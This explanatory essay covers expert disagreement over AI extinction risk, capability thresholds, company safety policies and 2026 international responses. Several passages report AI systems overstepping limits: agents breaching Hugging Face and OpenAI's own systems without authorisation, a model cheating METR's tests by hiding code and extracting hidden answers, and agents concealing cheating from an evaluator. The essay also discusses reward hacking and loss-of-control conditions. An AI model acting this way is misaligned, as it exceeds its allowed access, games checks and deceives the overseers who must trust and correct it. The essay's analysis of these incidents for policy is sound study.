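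Researchers in the 2023 round of the AI Impacts survey, which had 2,778 respondents, gave widely different estimates of existential risk. The survey asked how likely it was that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 1,321 researchers answered this version of the question, with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The lower half of the answers can have averaged no more than 5%, so the upper half must have averaged at least 27%. A government told only that the median was 5% will probably assume that each researcher thought the risk was about 5%, when many thought it was negligible or several times larger.

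AI Impacts defends its survey in a methodology FAQ, noting that respondents received four differently worded questions about outcomes like extinction. The median answer was 5% for three of the questions and 10% for the fourth. This is good evidence that the result does not depend on the wording of a single question. It does not show that the estimates are accurate, because people who are skilled at building AI systems may not be skilled at predicting the end of civilisation, and nobody has a record of forecasting extinctions.

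Who answers a survey can affect the result far more than how the question is worded. When the organisers of an event at Harvard asked their audience a similar question, the average answer was 50.5%. Their question added that AI development would continue "unimpeded", and it was asked more than two years later, but the average was probably high mainly because people who attend a talk on AI extinction are already worried about it. AI Impacts avoids this problem by inviting researchers based on their publications. It also found that most groups responded at similar rates in 2023, though worried people within each group may still have been more likely to respond.

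Surveys also ask about different events, so averaging their answers would be misleading. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a three-round survey of 272 experts in late 2025, who put the chance of catastrophe by 2030 above 10% for 18 of 24 risks under business as usual. A "catastrophe" could be either a million deaths or a loss of $100 billion, and a severe cyberattack might cause that loss without killing anyone. According to Insider.gr's account of a Bloomberg article (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked its 2026 panel about an AI catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity.

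Personal estimates are even harder to compare. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within ten years above 10%, as the L.A. Times reported in *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) gives two higher figures. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, said about 50% but gave no date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years without regulation or a coordinated slowdown.

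*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) lists estimates of 0% for Yann LeCun and about 50% for Geoffrey Hinton, both pioneers of deep learning. Hinton told the BBC in September 2026 that 10% within a decade was "not an unreasonable estimate", but also that "nobody knows how to estimate it", as the International Business Times reported in *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. Hinton's two figures need not conflict, because the 10% covers only a decade. His comment about estimation is a reason to give neither figure much weight.

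### When it might come

Researchers' forecasts for human-level AI have moved earlier. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, notes that AI Impacts' median respondent in 2022 gave it an even chance of arriving by 2060, and that a year later the date was 2047. But the median date in AI Impacts' 2023 survey for when machines could fully automate every occupation was 2116. The two 2023 answers are 69 years apart, even though being able to do every task and being able to do every job sound nearly the same.

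Forecasts a few years ahead are more useful because people can check them. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked when an AI would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a skilled person at least eight hours. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the median expert gave an even chance of this happening in 2030 or earlier. The corresponding year was 2028 for superforecasters, who are generalists with strong records of prediction, and 2037 for the public.

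The experts have been too cautious on such questions before. In another round, the median expert predicted that the best score on a hard programming benchmark would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. This is a good reason to expect capabilities sooner than the median expert does, but it is weaker evidence about when harm would follow.

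Even a careful survey can mislead when a report shortens its result. The institute asked panelists what share of their fellow panelists would choose each scenario of AI progress in 2030, and the average expert expected 23% to choose "rapid" progress. Its report at first presented this as a 23% probability of rapid progress. These are different measures, because if everyone were certain that 23% of the panel would choose "rapid", the chance that most of the panel would choose it would be zero. The institute restored the original wording after criticism, according to a comment beneath *Introducing LEAP*.

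Researchers also disagree about how advanced AI is now, which makes it harder for them to agree on when artificial general intelligence will arrive. Cybernews polled 103 researchers online in October 2026, according to *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (Playtech.ro, 2026). About 22% said that artificial general intelligence already exists, while 52% said that reaching it would take a fundamental breakthrough. The poll is too small to generalise from.

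### Whether AI could speed up its own development

The most important dispute about timing is whether AI systems could soon do most AI research and so produce years of progress in months. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) argue in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that preliminary evidence suggests they could. The 22 authors include both people building frontier models, such as OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's Jack Clark, and some of their best-known critics, such as Hinton and Bengio.

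AI systems that can do research create a feedback loop. They add to the workforce that makes AI more efficient, so the same chips can run more and better AI researchers. But each discovery is harder than the last. Whether progress speeds up depends on *r*, roughly the number of times software efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles. Progress accelerates for as long as *r* stays above 1, but slows if *r* is below 1, even after research is fully automated.

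Chan and colleagues cite estimates of *r* between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research. With those values and no other bottleneck, progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half of full automation.

Those conditions are demanding, and Chan and colleagues are open about how little they know:

- The estimates of *r* rely on limited data and simplified models.
- If experiments need proportionally more computing power as models grow, software alone could not cause an explosion. Nobody outside the companies has the data to tell.
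- Training runs can take three months or more, and there is no direct evidence on how far they would hold progress back.
- Researchers have no good data on which tasks will resist automation.

They also accept that superhuman AI might not greatly speed up technology in general, because laboratory experiments, supply chains and regulation would still take time. Their statement that AI is "on track" to automate most AI research within a few years therefore seems too firm. It relies partly on companies' self-reports, such as Anthropic's figure that AI completed 26% of the company's research and development work in August 2026 with only high-level supervision.

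Other evidence points to a wider range of opinion. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) cites an August 2025 forecast in which experts and superforecasters gave an 8–20% chance that growth in effective compute, which combines hardware and software gains, would triple by 2029. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks, but academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at frontier companies. The company researchers see more of the evidence, but they also work among people who expect their own project to change the world, and it is hard to know how much each affects their views.

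### What to do about it

Experts agree most on the remedies that require the least sacrifice from companies and countries. The Singapore Consensus reports "a high level of expert agreement on research priorities" across both, and explains that rivals can share much of this research while giving up little competitive advantage. Licensing or a pause in development would require much greater sacrifices.

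The Council on Foreign Relations surveyed 350 experts and found that most think AI governance is failing. Many fear that AI companies will gain power over the governments meant to oversee them. Opinion on slowing development is more divided. In the Cybernews poll, nearly four in ten researchers wanted to slow development of the most advanced systems. Field and colleagues found no agreement on governance even among researchers who thought it possible for AI to improve itself.

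### The sceptics' best arguments

LeCun has long argued that language models learn mostly from text and so lack a working model of the physical world, which they would need to plan as people do. He expects human-level AI to require a different design, into which engineers can build suitable goals and limits. He also sees no reason why being intelligent would make a system want to dominate.

LeCun may be right about the physical world, but that would not make current systems safe, because a program can do great damage through other programs. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents were supposed to complete a cybersecurity test separately. Chan and colleagues report that the agents instead coordinated over a makeshift message board, gained unauthorised internet access and broke into the AI company Hugging Face. None of this required a wish to dominate. The case does not rule out the better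 designs LeCun hopes for, but nobody has yet shown that their goals and limits would hold in a highly capable system.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, argues that neural networks generalise poorly beyond what they have seen in training, so systems with impressive scores are still unreliable. There is still evidence for this, as GPT-6 fails some research debugging tasks that experienced people can complete. When *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) tested agents on two unpublished research questions, the original researchers rejected both results. Seven of the twelve co-authors surveyed beforehand had expected creativity and judgment to be the weak point if the agents failed. But systems have improved faster than the median expert predicted, and their unreliability is not very reassuring once companies give an agent access to important systems.

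In *AI Existential Risk Probabilities Are Too Unreliable to Inform Policy* (2024), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster needs either similar past events to count or a tested theory to calculate from. They say forecasters have neither for human extinction caused by AI, so the probability estimates are guesses that look like measurements. This is the sceptics' strongest point, and Hinton partly concedes it in his own remark. It weighs most against costly policies that depend on these estimates, such as a long halt to development. It matters less for incident reporting or independent tests, which a government could justify simply because experts cannot rule out severe harm.

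Narayanan and Kapoor also expect institutions and physical obstacles to slow AI's effects. Eric Xing, a machine learning professor who also has a doctorate in microbiology, makes a similar point about engineered plagues in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*. He says building a virus depends on sequence, temperature and order, and one misplaced piece can ruin it. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project replies that a much smarter system could trick a person into doing the laboratory work. That would provide the physical labor but wouldn't solve the biological problems. Xing's objection is therefore a good argument against confident predictions of extinction, though a pathogen could kill millions without coming close to causing extinction.

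Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former OpenAI safety engineer, objects that scientific claims must be open to disproof. "AI will kill everyone within ten years" is a bad claim by this standard because nobody would be left to confirm it. But researchers can test many of the steps towards that outcome, including whether models resist shutdown or help novices in a laboratory.

### What more evidence could settle

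New data could narrow several of these disputes fairly soon. Companies could disclose how they divide spending among human researchers, experiments and AI labour. Chan and colleagues say outsiders need this information to estimate *r* properly. Laboratory trials would show whether current models that score highly on biology tests also give people practical help. Repeated tests on unpublished research questions would show whether agents still have poor judgment.

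More data will help less in estimating the probability of extinction. Forecasters can build a track record by predicting benchmark scores and AI incidents, and governments should give more weight to those with good records. But someone who predicts benchmark scores well may still be wrong about an unprecedented event. The theories that divide Field's two camps also lead to similar predictions about many ordinary uses of AI, so evidence from those uses will do little to show which camp is right.

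People would still disagree about some remedies even with perfect forecasts. Suppose two ministers agree that the chance of extinction from AI is 5%. One may refuse to take that risk whatever the benefits, while the other points to patients who would die waiting for medicines that faster AI progress might bring. They disagree about how much risk people may impose on others, including people not yet born, and about who should bear the harm from delay.

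## Why there is no agreed capability threshold

Besides deciding how much risk to accept, governments need a practical rule for which models require extra safeguards and when a developer should stop. Experts and governments have proposed four kinds of rule. People often call all four "thresholds", which makes them look more alike than they are.

### Compute, capability, risk and red lines

A compute threshold is a stated amount of training computation at which legal duties begin. The European Union's is 10^25 operations, or ten trillion trillion. Above that figure, according to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, regulators presume that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities". Its developer must then assess and reduce the risks it poses and report serious incidents. Engineers can estimate the figure before training starts, because a language model needs roughly six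 operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) in its training text:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The training took 3.8 × 10^25 operations, nearly four times the EU threshold.

A capability threshold describes what a model can do. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models defines one called CB-1. A model reaches CB-1 if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain a chemical or biological weapon and use it.

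A risk threshold limits the probability of a harm multiplied by its size. A one-in-a-million yearly chance of a million deaths and a one-in-a-thousand yearly chance of a thousand deaths both come to one expected death a year. Most people fear the larger disaster more, so regulators sometimes set a separate limit for it. In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), Britain's Health and Safety Executive judged the risk of an industrial accident killing 50 or more people intolerable if its estimated chance is above one in 5,000 a year. Governments have not agreed on any such figure for frontier AI.

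Red lines prohibit an outcome or a kind of behaviour outright. The World Economic Forum (2025) applies the term both to harmful uses of AI by people and to harmful actions by AI systems themselves. The best-known list for frontier AI comes from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists. In Beijing in March 2024 they agreed on five red lines, published as IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). They rule out AI systems that:

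- can copy or improve themselves unless people explicitly approve and help;
- take actions that unduly increase their own power and influence;
- substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the conventions on biological and chemical weapons;
- can carry out cyberattacks on their own that cause serious financial losses or similar damage;
- can consistently mislead their designers or regulators about whether they might cross the other four lines.

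A government that wants to prevent one of these outcomes has to work backwards from it. It first sets a risk threshold, which is the highest probability of the outcome it will accept. It then works out which abilities would make the outcome that likely, and it may use training compute to guess which models have those abilities. Accuracy drops at every step. Training compute is the easiest of the three to measure but the weakest indicator of harm. The UN Panel's preliminary report attributes recent progress partly to new training techniques and to models that do more computation when they answer a question. Better techniques produce more capable models from the same amount of training compute, and that amount doesn't include the computation models do when answering.

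Scientists have found it easiest to agree on red lines. The philosopher Toby Ord, who attended the Beijing meeting, reported "remarkable agreement" on them, according to Silicon UK. Vague wording probably helped, because "unduly", "substantially" and "serious" allow people with different limits in mind to sign the same sentence. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, they attacked a real company without being told to. Whether this showed the ability that the fourth red line forbids depends on how much damage counts as serious, and the scientists gave no figure.

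The same group acknowledged the problem at its next meeting, in Venice. Its statement, reproduced in Gardels's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, says that "we need to build further scientific consensus on risks and red lines". It proposes early-warning thresholds, meaning levels of capability at which a model may be close to crossing a red line. A developer whose model passed one would have to submit a safety case, an argument with evidence that the system has a low probability of causing harm. States could require independent experts to approve the case before the developer trained the model further or released it. This is a sensible way to connect red lines to things people can test, but the scientists did not specify the levels.

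### What followed the Seoul summit

Governments and companies came closest to a common approach at the Seoul summit in May 2024. Sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and China's Zhipu AI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to set out thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable unless the company adequately reduced them. If a company could not keep the risks below its thresholds, it would not develop or deploy the model. In a separate statement, 27 countries and the European Union agreed to work together on thresholds for severe risks.

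The companies had until the Paris summit of February 2025 to publish their policies, and most of the leading developers did. But the commitments did not require them to choose the same thresholds, and provided only that home governments should contribute "as appropriate". Governments also worked on thresholds themselves, but they produced no common one in Paris.

Since then, the network of government institutes has focused on how to test models. Its July 2026 guidance does not specify which test results would mean a model is too dangerous. Standards bodies have mostly standardised procedures. ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard for managing AI, requires an organisation to assess and treat its risks but does not list any capability that no model should have.

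The European code of practice for general-purpose AI, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025, is more demanding. Developers must define measurable risk tiers based on capability and say which safeguards each tier requires, but each company still writes its own tiers. Company policies also served as a foundation for California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. SB 53 requires large developers to publish the thresholds they use. Lawmakers have therefore required companies to have thresholds but let them decide what those thresholds are.

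The UN Panel reached a similar conclusion in July 2026. It found that leading developers had begun to restrict models that exceeded their thresholds, but that they set these thresholds themselves, "without standardized evaluation or external verification".

### How the companies' thresholds differ

The three best-known developers each use their own terms. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) notes that Anthropic has AI Safety Levels, OpenAI has High and Critical levels, and Google DeepMind has Critical Capability Levels. The table paraphrases OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 and Anthropic's June 2026 system card.

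| Threshold | Biological weapons | Cyberattacks |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021 | Removes obstacles to attacking on a larger scale, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets |
| OpenAI, Critical | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a threat without human involvement | Finds unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and builds working attacks without human involvement, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets from a general goal |
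| Anthropic, CB-1 | Significantly helps people with a basic technical background to make or obtain and use a known type of weapon | None among the policy's thresholds in the system card, which reports cyber tests separately |
| Anthropic, CB-2 | Replaces the scarce experts that a well-resourced team would need to develop a new weapon | As above |
| Google DeepMind, Critical Capability Level | Helps actors with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale |

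OpenAI and Anthropic both treat help for novices as less alarming than help in creating something new, but they measure a model's effect against different baselines. OpenAI's baseline is the tools available in 2021, while a tester who compares a new model with today's internet will usually find a smaller effect. Google DeepMind's wording refers to expected harm, which makes it partly a risk threshold, so a tester must estimate how many people would misuse the model in order to apply it. One model could therefore cross one company's threshold and stay below another's even if all three companies accepted the same test results.

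"Meaningful", "significantly" and "severe" also have no numerical definitions. Mengesha argues that companies have some reason to keep such triggers vague, because vagueness preserves their bargaining power with regulators and competitors, while a precise trigger limits what their managers can do later. A badly placed threshold also causes problems, because false alarms make people take it less seriously and missed dangers allow harm to build up.

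The thresholds also change. Anthropic's (2026) history of its Responsible Scaling Policy lists eight versions between September 2023 and May 2026, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 in July. Version 3.0 had a threshold for AI that compresses two years of progress into one, which could mean either that AI capabilities improve twice as fast or that researchers become twice as productive. Researchers could double their output without AI improving twice as fast, for instance if they ran short of computing power for experiments. Version 3.1 specified the first meaning.

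Another revision took effect on 26 May 2026, when Anthropic rewrote its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. Two weeks later it announced that Mythos 5 fell below the new version. Anthropic says it changed the wording to match the danger more closely, and it still added new biological safeguards to the public model, so there is no good reason to assume it moved the threshold to suit the product. But outsiders cannot rule that out as long as the same company writes the threshold, runs most of the tests and announces the result.

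### One model, three measurements

Even if governments agreed on a precise threshold, they would still have to measure whether a model had crossed it. A June 2026 test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol shows how badly such a measurement can go wrong.

METR (2026) tried to measure the model's time horizon, which expresses a model's ability as a length of time. Each software task in METR's test has a length, namely how long a skilled person needs to complete it. Models usually succeed on short tasks and fail on long ones, so METR fits a curve to the results. In simplified form, the chance of success on a task of length *t* is

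p(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

where *b* controls how steeply success falls. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is exactly one half, and *h* is the time horizon.

GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same basic agent set-up. In one task it hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests it had to pass. In another it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR's estimate of the model's time horizon varied widely depending on how it treated these attempts.

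Imagine a rule that requires extra safeguards for any model with a time horizon above 40 hours, about a working week. The number is invented, but the verdicts follow from METR's results:

| How METR counts cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval | Above 40 hours? |
|---|---|---|---|
| As failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | No |
| Not at all (discard those attempts) | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Yes, but very uncertain |
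| As success | More than 270 hours | None given | Yes |

The model's abilities are the same in all three rows, but the verdict changes from no to yes because the scoring differs. The interval in the middle row is so wide because the model cheated on several of the longest tasks, and excluding those attempts left METR with little evidence of how it performs on long tasks.

The right way to score cheating depends on which harm the threshold is meant to prevent. Someone who wants to know whether the model can replace a programmer should count cheating as failure, since the employer would not get working software. A regulator worried about systems that evade human restrictions may find the cheating more informative than the programming, although finding a bug in a test does not show that the model could do 270 hours of honest work. A rule that sets the threshold at "40 hours" is therefore incomplete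 unless it also specifies how to score cheating.

METR said that none of the three numbers was a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model did not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement, based on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. This judgement seems reasonable, but a government could not easily write it into law. METR also disclosed that OpenAI had to approve its post, said the review had not changed its conclusions, and warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

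### From an ability to a danger

Better scoring rules could fix part of the measurement problem. It is harder to infer from a test how much a model would help a real person cause harm. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) attempted this with the largest public trial so far, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*.

A randomized trial recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. It randomly assigned 76 to use the internet but no language models. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, both groups worked in a real laboratory, without instruction, on tasks that together resemble building a virus from a known genetic sequence. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used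 AI.

The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). A difference of one person is almost no evidence either way. People with AI did better on growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded compared with 55.3%, though chance could plausibly explain the gap. They also tended to get further through the steps of each task. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

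Hong and colleagues pooled the results from all five tasks and estimated that AI multiplied a novice's chance of success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Within that range, AI could have made novices about a quarter less likely to succeed or more than doubled their chances. If a threshold required safeguards for any model that doubled a novice's chance of success, this trial could not establish whether the models of 2025 had crossed it.

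The interval is wide mainly because so few people completed the central tasks. Before the trial, the researchers had assumed that about 19% would do so without AI and 40% with it. At the success rate they saw, a trial of this size had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, so its negative result is weak evidence of safety. Success rates of 5.2% against 6.6% do not prove that AI does not help, and Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as an estimate of the worst case.

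Even a precise result would not amount to a risk estimate, which requires something like:

expected harm = people who try × chance that each succeeds × harm from a success

The trial measured only part of the middle term, because the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials and participants did not have to combine the tasks into one project. Nobody has good data on how many people would try. A model that only slightly raised each person's chance of success could still add a great deal of risk if it also led many more people to think the attempt was worthwhile.

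Anthropic says in its June 2026 system card that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". This does not conflict with the findings of Hong and colleagues, who tested novices with models about a year older, while Anthropic was describing experienced teams. Anthropic's evidence also came from different exercises. In one, six pairs, each with a biologist and an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to plan a defence against a crop disease. Graders estimated that such plans would normally take 40 to 95 working days. Two of the three pairs with a general biologist outperformed all three pairs with a plant disease specialist. However, the exercise compared only six written plans, and nobody tried to carry them out in a laboratory.

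Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 had not crossed CB-2, its threshold for replacing scarce experts, but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment" than for earlier models. It reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1 in September, reporting "some uncertainty". The company found it difficult to say with full confidence whether Mythos 5 had crossed the lower threshold, CB-1, and decided to treat it as though it had.

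Such doubts helped end Anthropic's original approach. Its first policy promised to pause if a model reached a new level before the safeguards were ready. According to TuttoTech's *Anthropic ridimensiona la propria politica di sicurezza* (2026), the company was saying by February 2026 that biological tests could neither rule out a high risk nor demonstrate one, which made thresholds hard to use as clear red lines. Version 3.0 of the policy dropped the automatic pause.

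### How much risk is tolerable, and who decides

Even if governments could measure risk perfectly, they could disagree about when to act, because no experiment can determine how much value to place on avoiding a harm. Suppose a safeguard costs *C* and would fully prevent a harm of size *H* that has probability *p*. The safeguard is worth its cost when *p* × *H* is greater than *C*, so the threshold probability is *C*/*H*. If the safeguard costs $1 billion, a government that values the possible harm at $100 billion should act once the probability exceeds 1%, while one that values it at $1 trillion should act once it exceeds 0.1%. If every expert agreed that the probability was 0.5%, the first government would wait and the second would act, even if both understood the science correctly.

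People already disagree widely about which harms to count. SB 53 calls a risk catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause $1 billion in damage. The 2025 survey of 272 experts described earlier used a threshold of a million deaths or $100 billion in damage. Both thresholds are defensible for their purposes, but one meant to prevent the larger event might permit many of the smaller ones.

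The threshold also depends on whose losses are counted. A company that delays a model loses revenue, while much of the harm from a disaster would fall on people who have never used the product. The company therefore has a higher *C* and a lower *H* than society does, and will tend to set the threshold too high even if its managers are honest and careful. This is the best argument for taking the decision away from developers. Scientists have no special authority to make that decision either, and the UN Panel's mandate excludes policy advice.

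Competition makes the problem worse. The Indian Express reported in *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* that, under the February 2026 policy, Anthropic would not stop developing a dangerous model if a competitor had already released a comparable or better one. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, argued that if one developer stopped while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. He has a point, because a second dangerous model adds less risk when criminals can already use the first. But if every developer followed this rule, the least careful one would decide how much risk everyone else had to tolerate.

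Anthropic kept the right to pause when it saw fit. In November 2026 it suspended the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, according to Eadicicco (2026) in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Other companies and governments cannot plan around a voluntary pause as they could a mandatory one, because they do not know in advance what would start or end it, although it may protect the public just as well. Uncertainty about where the danger begins can itself discourage cooperation.

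### Ways to manage without an exact threshold

One proposal is to replace the single threshold with a range. Below the range a developer would have few duties, inside it the developer would have to produce more evidence, and above it the full safeguards would apply. The early-warning thresholds from Venice work roughly like this. With a range of 20 to 80 hours, however, one of METR's three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol falls below the range, one inside it and one above it, so the developer's duties would still depend on the disputed scoring.

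A range helps only if it is wider than the measurement error, or if the rules assign the burden of proof when results are uncertain. The Beijing statement places that burden on developers, who would have to show convincingly that their systems will not cross a red line. Anthropic's handling of CB-1 shows that this can work, since the company applied safeguards without first settling whether the model had crossed the threshold. The approach becomes burdensome if testers can never rule out a crossing, because then every new model needs the strictest safeguards.

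Regulators could also combine different kinds of evidence, as the AI Act already does to some extent. When the Commission decides whether to classify a model below the compute threshold as posing systemic risk, it must consider the model's number of parameters, the quality or size of its data and the amount of computation, among other criteria listed in Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models with Systemic Risk*. A developer whose model is above the threshold can try to show that the model's capabilities do not pose a systemic risk, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025).

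Using several tests protects against a single bad one, but someone has to decide how to combine the results. Suppose three independent tests each wrongly flag 10% of safe models. If one flag is enough to trigger safeguards, about 27% of safe models will trigger them. If all three tests must flag a model, and each misses 20% of dangerous models, the rule will miss about 49% of dangerous models. Real tests are also not independent. A model that recognises when it is being tested may distort all three results at once.

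A low provisional threshold avoids some of this trouble. If the imaginary rule for GPT-5.6 Sol had set the threshold at four hours instead of 40, all three of METR's estimates and both confidence intervals would have been above it. People could have kept arguing about how to score cheating without delaying the decision. A low threshold will also include many harmless models, so it suits inexpensive duties such as registering a model or letting outsiders test it, but would be a poor reason for a ban.

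The EU meant its training-compute threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations to be provisional. The European Commission's *Recital 111* page calls it an "initial threshold" that should change as technology does and be supplemented with benchmarks and other measures of capability. The Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) says the threshold was intended to capture the most advanced models of the time, which only a handful of companies were developing. By June 2025, the research institute Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above it. Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the figure when necessary, but it was still 10^25 in the text as of 27 July 2026. Provisional numbers tend to last because companies plan around them and officials have other work. Lawmakers could set an expiry date so that the threshold lapses unless it is reviewed.

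Governments can also impose duties that don't depend on how capable a model is, such as reporting incidents, protecting employees who raise concerns and publishing test methods. Mengesha proposes a public registry in which AI companies, cloud providers, government agencies and operators of critical infrastructure would file their plans for a common set of scenarios. Each organization would state what would make it act, what it would do and what resources it had set aside. Companies could post a bond and lose it if they failed to carry out their plans.

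The registry would show how far apart the companies' thresholds are without requiring anyone to agree on one. The differences are hard to see now because the companies' policies use different terms and comparisons. The registry would also record who had kept their word. Companies would probably resist the bonds, and some plans would have to stay confidential so that attackers could not exploit them.

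Even this proposal needs a rule about who must file. SB 53 reserves its heaviest duties for developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. These are crude measures of danger. They may be good enough for deciding who must file, because a mistake only burdens a company with some paperwork, but they are not good enough for deciding whether to stop a model's release. If the registry showed that one company planned to release a model that its competitors would withhold, a government would still need the legal authority to intervene and some basis for deciding which of them was right.

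## What international bodies did with the advice in 2026

In the summer of 2026, governments received expert advice about frontier AI and, within weeks, news of an incident that seemed to confirm it. Either the advice or the incident could explain what governments did next, and the order of events helps to distinguish their effects.

### Geneva and the breach

The UN Panel released its preliminary report on seven fields, from the economy to child safety, on 1 July. Delegates had five days to study it before governments met in Geneva for the first Global Dialogue. The Panel said it would present its findings there and that more than 30 of its 40 members could attend (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026).

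There is no clear sign that any government changed its view in Geneva because of the report. Guterres later said that 111 of the countries there had never taken part in a debate on AI before, according to Berliner Zeitung's *„Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit“*. Their presence made the talks more representative, but a country with no earlier position cannot show that it has revised one. The General Assembly had also left the negotiation of "common understandings" to the second session, in May 2027.

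According to the *Thematic Brief on AI Agents* from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, the activity by OpenAI's agents behind the Hugging Face breach lasted from May to July. The agents also cheated an evaluator, tried to hide it, and broke into parts of OpenAI's own systems. No human directed the individual steps. OpenAI disclosed the breach later in July, too late for the Panel's report, though some of the evidence was probably already in the company's logs while the Panel was finishing its text.

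Researchers disagreed almost at once about the cause of the breach. dpa-AFX's *AI Safety Debate Intensifies After OpenAI Model Breached Hugging Face Systems* (2026) describes one group that blamed weak containment and monitoring and another that blamed training for giving the models unintended goals. Critics also accused OpenAI of trying to contain more capable models instead of slowing their development.

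OpenAI writes in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it first saw the breach mainly as a security issue. It later concluded that its models had resorted to "misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks", citing the technical report on the incident as evidence. In this case a developer revised its belief about causes, and the evidence came from an investigation of the incident rather than from an international body.

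### What the Panel concluded and declined to predict

The UN Panel published its brief on 21 September, as world leaders gathered in New York for the General Assembly. The brief relied on disclosures by both companies, METR's independent August investigation, and wider research.

In its press release *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI drew the immediate lesson that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity practices. The second lesson, which worried the Panel more, was that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and conceal what they do.

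Ordinary mistakes and conflicting goals need different remedies. In the brief, quoted in Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'*, the Panel explains that a system that makes ordinary mistakes usually improves as it becomes more competent. But if its actions consistently serve a goal that conflicts with the user's intentions, which the Panel calls misalignment, better planning can make the problem worse. For example, a model that has learned to cheat on tests will cheat more skilfully as it improves.

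The brief attributes such behaviour partly to reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing the intended task, and reward tampering, in which it interferes with the scoring itself. Better passwords and network barriers would make a breach harder but would not change what training had rewarded.

Bengio said that researchers had long expected loss of control to require three conditions: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it. He said all three had now come together outside a laboratory. These conditions also help explain the July dispute. People who wanted stronger containment were trying to change the environment, those who wanted better training were trying to change the goal, and those who wanted slower development were trying to limit the capability. They could agree on how the breach happened and still disagree about which condition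 to address first.

The Panel did not estimate how likely severe loss of control is, or when it might happen. It wrote that some experts find human marginalisation and extinction plausible while others dismiss them as highly unlikely, and that no reliable estimate exists. It added that this uncertainty is not evidence that people will keep control of more capable agents.

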